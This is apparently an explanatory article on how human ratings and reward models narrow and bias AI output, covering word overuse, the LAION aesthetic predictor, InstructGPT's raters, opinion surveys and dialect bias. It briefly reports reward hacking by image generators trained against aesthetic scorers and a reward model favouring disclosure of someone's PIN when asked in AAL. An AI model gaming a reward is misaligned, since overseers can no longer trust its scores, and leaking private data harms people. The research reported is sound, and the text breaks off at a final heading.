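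When asked to name a US state, Claude Sonnet 4 kept answering with a few states such as California and Texas. When asked for a distribution over states, it gave probabilities that closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of pre-training text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar gap. Models that should have chosen evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. In some cases that option was over a million times more likely than the alternatives, so the usual settings for adding randomness could not balance the choices.

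Zhang and colleagues tested how much variety verbalized sampling recovers by having versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model write poems and scoring how much the poems differed in meaning. After the model was trained on preference data, its poems kept 23.8% of the pre-trained model's variety with ordinary requests and 66.8% with verbalized sampling. Across several commercial and open models, verbalized sampling raised variety in creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of ordinary requests.

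Much of this gain comes from asking for several answers at once. Human judges rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes scored 1.83 with ordinary requests, 2.93 when the prompt asked for a list and 3.01 when it also asked for probabilities. Asking for probabilities helped more with poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no consistent advantage over a plain request for many answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87% with verbalized sampling, while a small Llama model did slightly better with verbalized sampling.

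Verbalized sampling also doesn't track what the model wrote for other people, so a company that generates thousands of stories may still see the same names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested ways to prevent this on 20 models and in four languages. Banning the overused names led the models to overuse others, and cut the share of names that real people have by more than half. In a better method, the model wrote a story with blanks for the names, proposed several sets of names with probabilities, and chose among them using a running count of names already used. This reduced the chance that any two characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%.

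These results show that trained models still contain much of the variety they seem to have lost. They do not show what suppressed it, because asking for a range of answers could help regardless of the cause.

### "Delve" and other overused words

Chatbots are known for using words that people seldom write, although typicality bias on its own should make rare words rarer. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward identified 21 words, such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", that ChatGPT used more than human authors did and that had spread rapidly in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason.

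To see whether raters could be responsible, Juzek and Ward showed 201 people in India pairs of abstracts for the same paper, one with at least three of the words and one with none. The 607 usable choices showed no significant preference. Participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated it with AI. The test was also flawed because Juzek and Ward had instructed ChatGPT to use particular words, and a word like "surpasses" makes an abstract worse if nothing in the study surpassed anything.

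Juzek and Ward (2025) avoided this problem in their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They had two versions of a small Llama model continue the same 9,853 abstracts, one only pre-trained and the other also fine-tuned and trained on preferences. The second used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the first, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. Juzek and Ward then generated 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts without asking for any particular words. They removed versions containing notorious AI words, such as "delve", and kept 30 pairs of similar length that differed most in their use of the remaining overused words.

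Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After they removed careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the version with more of the overused words. They report this as highly significant, but their test treats every choice as independent, even though each person made up to 20. They also fitted a model that accounts for this, and its standard error implies a 95% range of about 49% to 55%, which includes an even split.

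Even if the preference is real, it is too small to explain the largest increases. A 52.4% preference multiplies the odds of the preferred text by 2.6 at β = 10, but "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. When the version with more overused words contained "nuanced", people chose it only 46.6% of the time. Some other part of training, such as the examples used in fine-tuning, probably contributed.

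The experiments provide little evidence about the effect of raters' regional English. Alex Hern, a journalist at the Guardian, suggested in 2024 that "delve" might come from raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the word could be more common. Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English, a set of text collections from different countries, and did not find the 21 words to be especially common in any national variety. Most of those collections have only about a million words, so they could miss differences in rare words. The later experiment did not test "delve", and it had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so nobody knows whether raters there would have chosen differently. Juzek and Ward suggest two other explanations. The first is that raters tend to be young and may prefer words that are gaining popularity, as most of the overused words were before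 chatbots existed. The second is that hurried raters anywhere may treat impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality.

The lighthouse stories are also hard to explain by familiarity. Hamilton and Mimno found that "Elias" appears 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, but only 2.7 times in recent novels and 4.0 times in fiction from the web. They traced the pattern through the training data of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used after pre-training contained any of eleven tell-tale words such as "Elias", "Elara" and "lighthouse". The share was 3% in the fine-tuning examples and 8% among the chosen answers in the preference data. Many of the other stories involved copyrighted characters or adult content, so Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training favours lighthouse stories because they are safe. Typicality bias could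 still have played a part. If a model's other stories all differ from one another, even an uncommon story can be its most likely answer to "Write a story", and sharpening would then make it even more likely.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to offer a "Nerdy" personality. The reward signal for that personality favoured playful language in general, but it also unintentionally gave higher scores to answers with these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers without that personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the data for fine-tuning a later model.

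### Variety lost before raters choose anything

Zhang and colleagues' own figures suggest that typicality bias is not the only cause of the loss. On their scale, the pre-trained model's poems scored 45.4% for variety. The score fell to 20.8% after fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and to 10.8% after training on preference data. About 70% of the loss therefore came before the model had learned from any comparison, and typicality bias cannot explain that part.

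*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed this process through three versions of OLMo 3 on 15 kinds of task. The Think version first learned to reason step by step from examples written by two other AI models. The Instruct version started from Think's first stage and then learned from a wider range of sources. The third version went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. All three ended with reinforcement learning that mostly rewarded answers that can be checked automatically. The table shows changes in variety of meaning, as percentage points of the pre-trained model's level.

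| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference data | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Training on preference data reduced variety by 23 points in the Instruct version and by 4 in the other, which had less variety left after fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training data, because both versions used the same sequence of methods. Some of the Instruct comparisons came from GPT models, so even the 23-point drop may be weak evidence about human raters.

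Losing some of this variety was an improvement. The disappearance of wrong answers accounted for 62% of the drop on one set of programming problems, but only 17% on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the pre-trained model's more than 97% of the time. The trained models also used a more varied vocabulary, but their stories were more alike, so a reader who looked only at the wording could miss the repetition.

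Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that fine-tuning on more examples made stories less varied, even without preference data. Among the public models they compared, larger pre-trained models produced more varied stories than smaller ones, but after the developers' full training the larger models' stories were usually less varied. Asking for several stories at once helped but did not restore the original variety.

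Fine-tuning can also increase variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures the chance that two answers to the same question match. For the two jokes in the earlier example, this chance is 52% when the split is 60 to 40 and 89% when it is 94 to 6. The researchers tested four small models on questions from three large opinion surveys. Three of the models typically repeated an answer 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people from the same demographic group did. After fine-tuning on at least about 3,000 real responses, all four were typically within 10% of the human rate on every survey. On programming tasks, two of the models started out more varied than human programmers, and fine-tuning made them less varied.

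These findings are compatible with those of Springer and colleagues if fine-tuning moves a model towards the level of variety in its examples. Survey responses contain the full range of human opinion, whereas answers written by one or two other AI models may contain very little variety. One of the four models became more repetitive at first, so a small sample of human answers can reduce variety before a larger one increases it.

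If raters really do prefer conventional text, collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of α more precise, and training at the same β would narrow the model just as much. Skobelev and colleagues note that a reward model that predicts raters perfectly can still preserve this preference. Researchers could test how much of the narrowing is due to raters by training two copies of a model, one on ordinary comparisons and one on comparisons reweighted so that the likelier of two equally good answers wins half the time. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting reward models to future work.

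## An image-scoring model built on a few people's taste

Developers of image generators have used people's ratings at an earlier stage than RLHF, to choose which pictures a model learns from. A well-documented case is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small model that scores an image by how much people would like it. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, built it in 2022 for LAION, a non-profit he had founded to create open training data. LAION had collected 5.86 billion captioned images from the web, too many for people to look through, so it used the predictor to select appealing ones. Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely used image generators, was trained on those images.

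In *The Algorithmic Gaze*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) tested the predictor on two large art collections and traced how Schuhmann made it. Part of that history came from an unlisted YouTube video they found by searching LAION's public chat server.

### How the predictor chose training images

The predictor relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting description get similar lists. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers for the picture:

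s(x) = w · e(x) + b

Here e(x) is CLIP's list of numbers for image x, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training sets w and b so that the scores come close to ratings people gave on a scale from 1 to 10. Like a reward model, the predictor stands in for human raters, but it learned from ratings of single images rather than comparisons. It also ignores the caption, so a blurred photo gets the same score whether or not anyone wanted blur.

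Schuhmann used his own taste to decide how the model would learn from other people's ratings. In *LAION-Aesthetics*, Schuhmann (2022) reports that some more complex versions predicted the ratings slightly better, but that this simple design put web images in the most appealing order. In the video, he gives his "subjective taste" as the reason for using each of three sets of ratings once.

LAION scored 2.37 billion images with English captions and published the ones above various cut-offs. A stricter cut-off acts like a larger β in RLHF, because it turns a small difference in scores into a large difference in how often images pass. LAION's counts roughly fit a bell curve with a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 0.55. Suppose one kind of picture scores 0.2 points lower than the rest on average, with the same spread. The last column shows its chance of passing as a percentage of the chance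 for other pictures.

| Cut-off | Images kept | Share of all images scored | Relative chance for a kind of picture that scores 0.2 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 million | 25% | 59% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% | 33% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% | 24% |

The makers of Stable Diffusion used the cut-off of 5. According to the model card, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion*, they trained the first version without an aesthetic filter and then continued only on images that scored above 5. The early training therefore included many images that the filter would have excluded. In the last version listed, about 63% of the training steps used filtered images.

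Researchers often fine-tune other models on the images that score above 6.5, and some report the share of generated images above that score as a measure of quality. Taylor and colleagues used this cut-off in their audit, so their pass rates are for a much stricter filter than the one used for Stable Diffusion.

### Who gave the ratings

| Source | Images | Raters | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
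| AVA | 255,530 photographs | Members of a photography competition site | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-made images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from the web | 18 volunteers | 1.5 |

The photographs and votes in AVA come from DPChallenge, an English-language site where members enter pictures on a set theme and score one another's entries. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp looked up the site's 50 most active reviewers, who had written more than 7.5 million reviews. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe.

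For the second source, volunteers generated images with a chat bot and rated the results. Biderman's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* reports over 176,000 ratings. The 50 most active people gave 87.4% of them, or about 3,100 each, while the other 244 gave about 90 each. According to the dataset's documentation, the raters were mostly Western AI developers and enthusiasts whose taste would lean towards fantasy and the "nerdy". Nobody documented who the 18 volunteers behind LAION-Logos were.

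These small groups had far more influence on the predictor than their share of the ratings. AVA contains about 54 million votes and the other two sources about 216,000 combined, or 0.4% of the total. But each image counted once in training, however many people had rated it, so the two smaller sources supplied 40% of the examples. One enthusiast's score for an AI-made picture carried as much weight as the average of 210 votes on a photograph. If the 50 most active enthusiasts spread their ratings evenly over the images, their scores were the targets for about 30% of the training examples.

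### What passed and what did not

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Most showed landscapes or people.

| Museum department | Images | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
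| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.41 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 49 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.30 | 0 |

If the African, Egyptian and Islamic departments had passed at the museum's overall rate, about 23 of their images would have passed. The medians show that even Stable Diffusion's milder cut-off would have kept more than half of the European paintings but less than half of the Islamic art.

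The second collection, WikiArt, has 81,444 works, mainly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. About 6% of the Realist works passed, compared with 0.5% of the Cubist works and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. The works that passed included 208 of the 214 by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, and 1 of the 762 by Pablo Picasso.

Cityscapes had the highest pass rate of any genre, 11.7%, but much of that comes from two painters, Cortès and Antoine Blanchard. Blanchard, who also painted city streets, had 168 of 170 works above the line. If all of the two painters' pictures count as cityscapes, only about 4% of everyone else's cityscapes passed, which is close to the rate for landscapes. The predictor may give especially high scores to one style of street painting rather than to street scenes in general.

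For LAION's own web images, Taylor and colleagues compared captions above and below the line, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log(share of passing images whose captions contain a term / share of all images whose captions contain it)

A positive value means that the filter let through more of these images than chance would. Captions that mentioned women had positive values, while those that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people had negative ones. Images were more likely to pass if their captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians, and less likely if they mentioned Jews or Muslims. Captions that mentioned Asian or African people also had higher values than those that mentioned Europeans, but this may reflect the captions more than the pictures, since people seldom write that someone in a photo is white. Buschek and Thorp add that website owners write many of these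 captions for search engines, to sell products. A caption that mentions women may therefore indicate fashion photography, which the predictor could score highly for its lighting.

The filter also changed whose work the models learned from. In the wider collection, the 25 largest sources were mainly shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts. Among images scoring above 6.5, sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px, were much more prominent.

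### Do the raters explain the results?

Taylor and colleagues argue that the predictor's preferences reflect its raters and training images. The raters were mostly Western, about 60% of the training images were photographs, and realistic Western pictures scored well. The researchers suggest that the predictor measures photorealism more than beauty.

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, supports this with a different kind of test. Xu made the skin slightly lighter or darker in 210 real photographs of faces and changed nothing else. Either edit lowered the predictor's score by about as much as an equal change to the rest of the picture did. The predictor therefore seemed to penalise departures from a natural photograph, and it showed only a very slight preference for lighter skin. The same edits to 54 AI-made faces suggested a strong preference for darker skin, so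 testing only those faces would have led to the wrong conclusion about how the predictor scores real people.

Photorealism can't fully explain the museum results, though. The two artists with the most works above the line were Katsushika Hokusai (32) and Utagawa Hiroshige (23), whose prints use flat colour and bold outlines. Taylor and colleagues respond that Western artists have long been fascinated by Japanese art. That may be true, but an explanation based on Western taste is hard to test if it can account for both high and low scores.

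The museum's departments differ in the kinds of art they hold as well as in culture. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score in the museum, and medieval art had no image above the line, although both are central to the Western tradition. Like the African and Egyptian departments, these two hold many sculptures, vessels and other objects, and the predictor gives low scores to photographs of objects. A fairer test of cultural bias would compare paintings with paintings, for example Persian miniatures with European paintings of the same period.

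The ratings also did not all measure the same thing. The enthusiasts rated how much they liked an image, but DPChallenge members judged how well a photo answered a theme. *AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012), the paper that introduced the dataset, found that gloomy themes drew low scores. Entries for "Despair" averaged 4.79 and those for "Fear" 4.80, while most themes averaged close to the middle of the scale. The predictor was trained without the themes. A frightening photo could have lost points because voters disliked the subject, because it was badly made or because it did not fit the theme, and in all three cases the predictor learned to score similar pictures lower.

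CLIP may also introduce bias. The predictor scores each image using only the numbers CLIP produces to represent it, and OpenAI has not disclosed the images it used to train CLIP. An audit of the finished predictor cannot separate CLIP's influence from the raters'.

Because the ratings are public, researchers could retrain the predictor without one source at a time, which would help identify the cause of the ranking. An even easier check would use Schuhmann's first version, which also used CLIP but was trained only on 5,000 ratings of AI-made images. If it ranked the museum's departments in the same order, the competition photographs could not be the main cause.

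### What averaging discarded

AVA records how many people gave each score, but the predictor learned only the average. With a cut-off of 6.5, a picture that everybody rates 7 would pass even though nobody loves it, while one that half the voters rate 9 and the other half rate 3 would fail because it averages 6.

Murray and colleagues found that, among photos with similar average scores, the ones people disagreed about tended to have unusual subjects or techniques, while the ones people agreed on tended to be conventional. One disputed photo, entered under the theme "Faceless", averaged 5.46 with a variance of 5.27, which means scores were typically about 2.3 points from the average. Comments suggest that many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude. A filter based on averages passes a disputed picture only if its admirers outweigh the people who dislike it, though it does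 not penalise disagreement itself.

In the other two sources, the typical image had a single rating, so one person's reaction on one day, rather than an average, counted as the image's quality. The predictor had to fit all these ratings with one set of weights. Where two raters' tastes differed, its scores could only fall between theirs, closer to those of whoever had rated more images.

### How newer image models learn taste

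Developers now say less about their training data. The model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024, mentions "filtered publicly available data" but does not name the filter, so outsiders cannot tell whether LAION's predictor was used.

Learned taste is now also used in later stages of training. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used perceived aesthetic quality as a reward for an image generator, much as RLHF does for text. Training heavily on such a reward can lead to reward hacking, where the model produces images that score well for the wrong reasons. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) tries to limit this by scoring each image alongside a slightly noisy copy, which helps offset the scorer's general biases.

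Many newer scorers learn from comparisons or rankings and take the prompt into account. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested five of them on faces. They used an editing model to strengthen or weaken one feature at a time, such as age or a pointed nose, and measured how closely the scores followed each change. The table shows the results for attractiveness for four of the five scorers.

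| Reward model | What its raters did | Correlation of score with attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Ranked images by appeal, fit to the prompt and quality | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Clicked the image they personally preferred | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Ranked images by appeal, fit to the prompt and quality | 0.52 |
| ImageReward | Ranked images by fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness | 0.30 |

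Attractiveness was the strongest influence on every model except ImageReward, whose raters were given the instructions least concerned with personal liking. To test whether instructions matter, Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank faces by either image quality or aesthetic preference. Everyone was told that the faces were AI-made, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, both groups ranked the faces they found attractive higher, and the effect was larger in the group asked about aesthetic preference. The pattern could count as a taste in that group, but it was a bias in the group asked about image quality, because a person's looks don't affect how sharp a photograph is.

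The evidence that raters caused this pattern is better than the evidence for LAION's predictor, because the reward models PickScore and HPSv2 can be compared with CLIP, which both started from. Attractiveness was not among the five features that most affected CLIP's scores, so the preference for attractive faces probably came from the human choices. Attractiveness was not among the top five for LAION's predictor either.

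*Position* (2025) makes a similar comparison using prompts that ask for unconventional images. Most of the reward models it tested were worse than the CLIP and BLIP models they had started from at picking which of two pictures fitted the prompt, and HPSv3 did worse than chance. Training on preferences had apparently taught the models to choose the prettier picture over the one the user had asked for.

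Optimising against these scorers can change who appears in a picture. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues raised images' scores by adjusting the random noise that an image generator starts from, without retraining the generator. They started from images of Black people, with prompts that did not mention race. After optimisation with ImageReward or HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the people as white. Optimising with PickScore raised the share of images that a filter flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 points for women and 7 points for men. In *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a model that fills in missing parts of pictures produced results that were too bright, detailed and vivid after training on HPSv2. Combining several reward models gave more balanced results, presumably because their biases partly cancelled out.

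Other researchers predict each person's taste separately, which avoids averaging across people but requires ratings from each person. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) had 30 people in their twenties, 25 of them men, each rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5. A language model interviewed each person about what they liked and turned the answers into features to look for, such as a particular mood or story. The system combined these features with a conventional image model trained on that person's ratings.

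On 45 photographs held back for testing, the system's predictions were off by about 0.55 points on average. They were more accurate than the other participants' average rating, and more accurate than the guesses of people who had studied the person's ratings and interview, whose guesses leaned towards their own taste. The predictions were even closer to the original ratings than the participants' own second ratings of the same photographs, made more than two weeks later. A single rating is therefore an unreliable record of even one person's taste, and most of the AI-made images behind LAION's predictor had only one. The full system's error was only 2.3% lower overall than that of the conventional image model alone, but it was an average of 21% lower on photographs that the person had given the top score.

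## Whose opinions and whose English a reward model favours

Language models also learned from small groups of people at first. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on the choices of about 40 contractors hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI selected them. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. OpenAI looked for people who agreed with its researchers on about 75% of the flags and rankings and whose replies scored about 6 out of 7. It could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive text.

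This screening favoured people who already judged answers as the researchers did. Of the nineteen raters who later filled in an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Nearly three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and almost nine in ten had a university degree.

The raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, who had not taken the screening test and whose choices OpenAI did not use for training, agreed with one another on 77.3%. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so the data seldom showed where raters would have disagreed.

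Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", and they do not claim that this was the right group. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Customers also influenced the result by supplying most of the prompts, and the first people on the customer waiting list were OpenAI employees. The instructions changed during the project, so raters put helpfulness first when they produced the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model.

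To test whether the reward model had learned only these raters' quirks, Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices were in the training data. So most of the preferences the model could predict were shared across the pool. But everyone in the pool had passed the same screening, so people who would have failed it, or never applied, might have chosen differently.

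### Whose survey answers models match

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. They recorded the probability that each model assigned to each option and compared it with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Their measure of similarity is

similarity = average over all questions of 1 − W/(N − 1)

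Here N is the number of options. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the scale that one set of answers would have to move to match the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table shows some of the scores for two OpenAI models: davinci, which had only been pre-trained, and text-davinci-003, which had also been through RLHF.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
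|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from every group in the table, including liberals, though people often cite this result as evidence that human feedback makes models more liberal. The closest match did shift, from moderates to liberals and from poorer to richer people. But text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option, such as approving of Joe Biden, whereas people in every group disagree with one another. On contentious topics, its answers were close to the most common answers among liberals and moderates. Strong optimisation can have this effect, as it does when a model chooses an option 98% of the time that people prefer 60% of the time.

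The measure penalises such certainty heavily. If a group splits 60% to 40% on a two-option question, a model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.6, while one that gives each answer half the time scores 0.9.

Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's later models resemble the InstructGPT raters, who were young and well educated. They also warn that nobody can confirm the link, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or the raters behind its commercial models. Other results in the paper weaken the case for a link. All nine models matched people over 65 poorly, including those not trained on human feedback. A model from AI21 Labs that was tuned on human feedback stayed close to the models that were not.

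Later work raises doubts about surveying models at all. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models. The order and labels of the options largely determined the answers, and models tended to choose whichever option was labelled A. When the order was randomised, the answers became more evenly spread across the options. The groups that the models seemed to represent best were then those whose own answers were most evenly spread.

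Other details of the method also affect the results. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reversed the options or asked for a number instead of words, which often moved a model's answers by more than countries typically differ from one another. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the options moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, had a small Mistral model reason before it answered. When its answers were sampled at random, as in normal use, they were about as close to Americans' answers as those of another Western country. When the model always produced its most likely text, its answers were further from Americans' than Iranians' answers are.

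Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompts and shuffled options, and report that their results held. Text-davinci-003 also didn't spread its answers evenly, but almost always clearly favoured one option. The shift towards liberal answers is therefore probably real for that model on multiple-choice questions. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether it would appear in conversation.

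### Scores for African American Language

Reward models can also favour one kind of English. African American Language (AAL) is a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how 17 reward models scored AAL against White Mainstream English (WME), their name for what many people call standard American English.

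*Rejected Dialects* compared how accurately 17 reward models judge answers in White Mainstream English (WME) and African American Language (AAL). It took 1,843 examples from RewardBench, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and used a set of rules to convert all three texts into AAL. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" A reward model should score the better answer higher in both versions. All 17 were less accurate on the AAL version, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the PIN question was in WME, but favoured an answer that gave out the number when the question was in AAL.

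Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of matching texts in the two varieties. Every reward model scored WME higher on the converted texts, with a moderate to large standardised gap (Cohen's d of 0.44 to 1.03). Results were mixed for 2,365 pairs written by people, most of them tweets and their WME equivalents. Six reward models favoured WME, nine favoured AAL and two had no clear preference.

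The conversion rules may explain part of this difference. In earlier work, AAL-speaking students rated texts converted with one of the two sets of rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. The reward models may have given lower scores to awkward text as well as to dialect, which could also explain some of the lost accuracy. The human texts are an imperfect test too, because they had no prompts and did not resemble the answers that reward models normally score. Nobody has yet run the test on prompts and answers that AAL speakers wrote.

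In a third test, the prompt was in AAL and the answer was in either variety. Every reward model scored the WME answer higher, so training on these scores would push a chatbot to answer AAL speakers in WME. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A preference for WME answers could therefore be a taste that some AAL speakers share, whereas giving out a PIN because the question lacks an "is" is a mistake by anyone's standard.

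None of this shows that raters disliked AAL. Mire and colleagues suggest that the reward models' preference data contained too little AAL for the models to judge it well. Raters' general liking for predictable text could also have contributed, since a language model trained on little AAL will predict it less well.

### Better benchmark scores and social bias

Improving reward models in general does not reliably remove such problems. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) ran 24 models with published RewardBench scores through tests of safety, ethics and stereotyping. In one test, a reward model scores two continuations of a short text, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The table shows how closely the ranking of models on each test matched their RewardBench ranking, where 1 would mean the two were identical.

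| Result | Correlation with RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, moral and ethical questions | 0.80 |
| Avoiding stereotypes about race | 0.56 |
| Avoiding stereotypes about religion | 0.52 |
| Avoiding stereotypes about gender | −0.37 |
| Size of gender bias on a separate test | −0.09 |

With only 24 models, a correlation of −0.37 could be due to chance, so the table doesn't establish that better reward models do worse on gender, though it gives no sign that they do better.

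Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined five well-known reward models more closely. The leading ones favoured the continuation that contradicted the stereotype for race and religion, but the stereotypical one for gender and profession. These opposite biases nearly cancel when averaged, so a biased reward model can look neutral. When the alternative was a sentence unrelated to the text, four of the five chose the stereotype in 87–95% of pairs, probably because it made sense in context. A reward model could do better on that test by ignoring the context, so avoiding stereotypes is not always a sign of good judgement.

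These results describe reward models, and the raters may not be responsible for them. Two of the five reward models were ArmoRM and a model trained on the Skywork data, most of which came from AI judges. A reward model may also inherit stereotypes from the language model it was built from.

### How much a rater's group explains

The company Prolific studies the raters themselves in a project called HUMAINE. Each participant talks to two unnamed AI models about any subject, compares them on four qualities, including communication style and trust, and picks an overall winner. As of June 2026, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 116,536 conversations, 23,707 people in Britain and the United States, and 50,769 votes with a clear winner. Prolific sells access to raters, so it has a commercial interest in how companies choose them. It also keeps the conversations private, so outsiders can't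 check the analysis.

Age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in how much people wrote in optional comments, though the report's best-known finding describes this as 1% of how people judge. To study judgement itself, Prolific sorted the votes into three styles. In 42% of votes, almost all of a person's ratings pointed to the same winner. In 41%, some qualities decided the vote and the others were tied. In the other 17%, the person chose a winner they had rated lower on at least one quality. People tended to repeat their style, but its link to demographic group was very weak, at about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither the 1% nor the 0.05 measures which model people chose.

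In Prolific's rankings, DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship place three or four positions higher among Americans than among Britons, and the reverse is true of Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models. Prolific explains that a tendency too slight to predict one person's vote can still change a ranking when averaged over thousands of people.

Slight tendencies matter even more in training, because optimisation amplifies them. Suppose one group of raters picks answer A over answer B 55% of the time and an equally large group picks it 45% of the time. Each group is 0.05 from the overall average of 0.5, so a rater's group explains 0.05²/(0.5 × 0.5), or 1%, of the variance in choices. The next table shows what happens if a developer changes the mix of raters, starting from a base model that gives each answer half the time.

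| Raters from the first group | Raters' choices for A | Model gives A at β = 2 | Model gives A at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 80% | 53% | 56% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 47% | 44% | 23% |
| 0% | 45% | 40% | 12% |

A developer who hired only the second group instead of only the first would get a model with nearly the opposite habit, even though group membership explains just 1% of the raters' choices. The effect depends on the groups leaning in different directions on the same kind of answer. If both picked A 55% of the time, the mix of raters would make no difference.

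### Why predictions stop at about 66%

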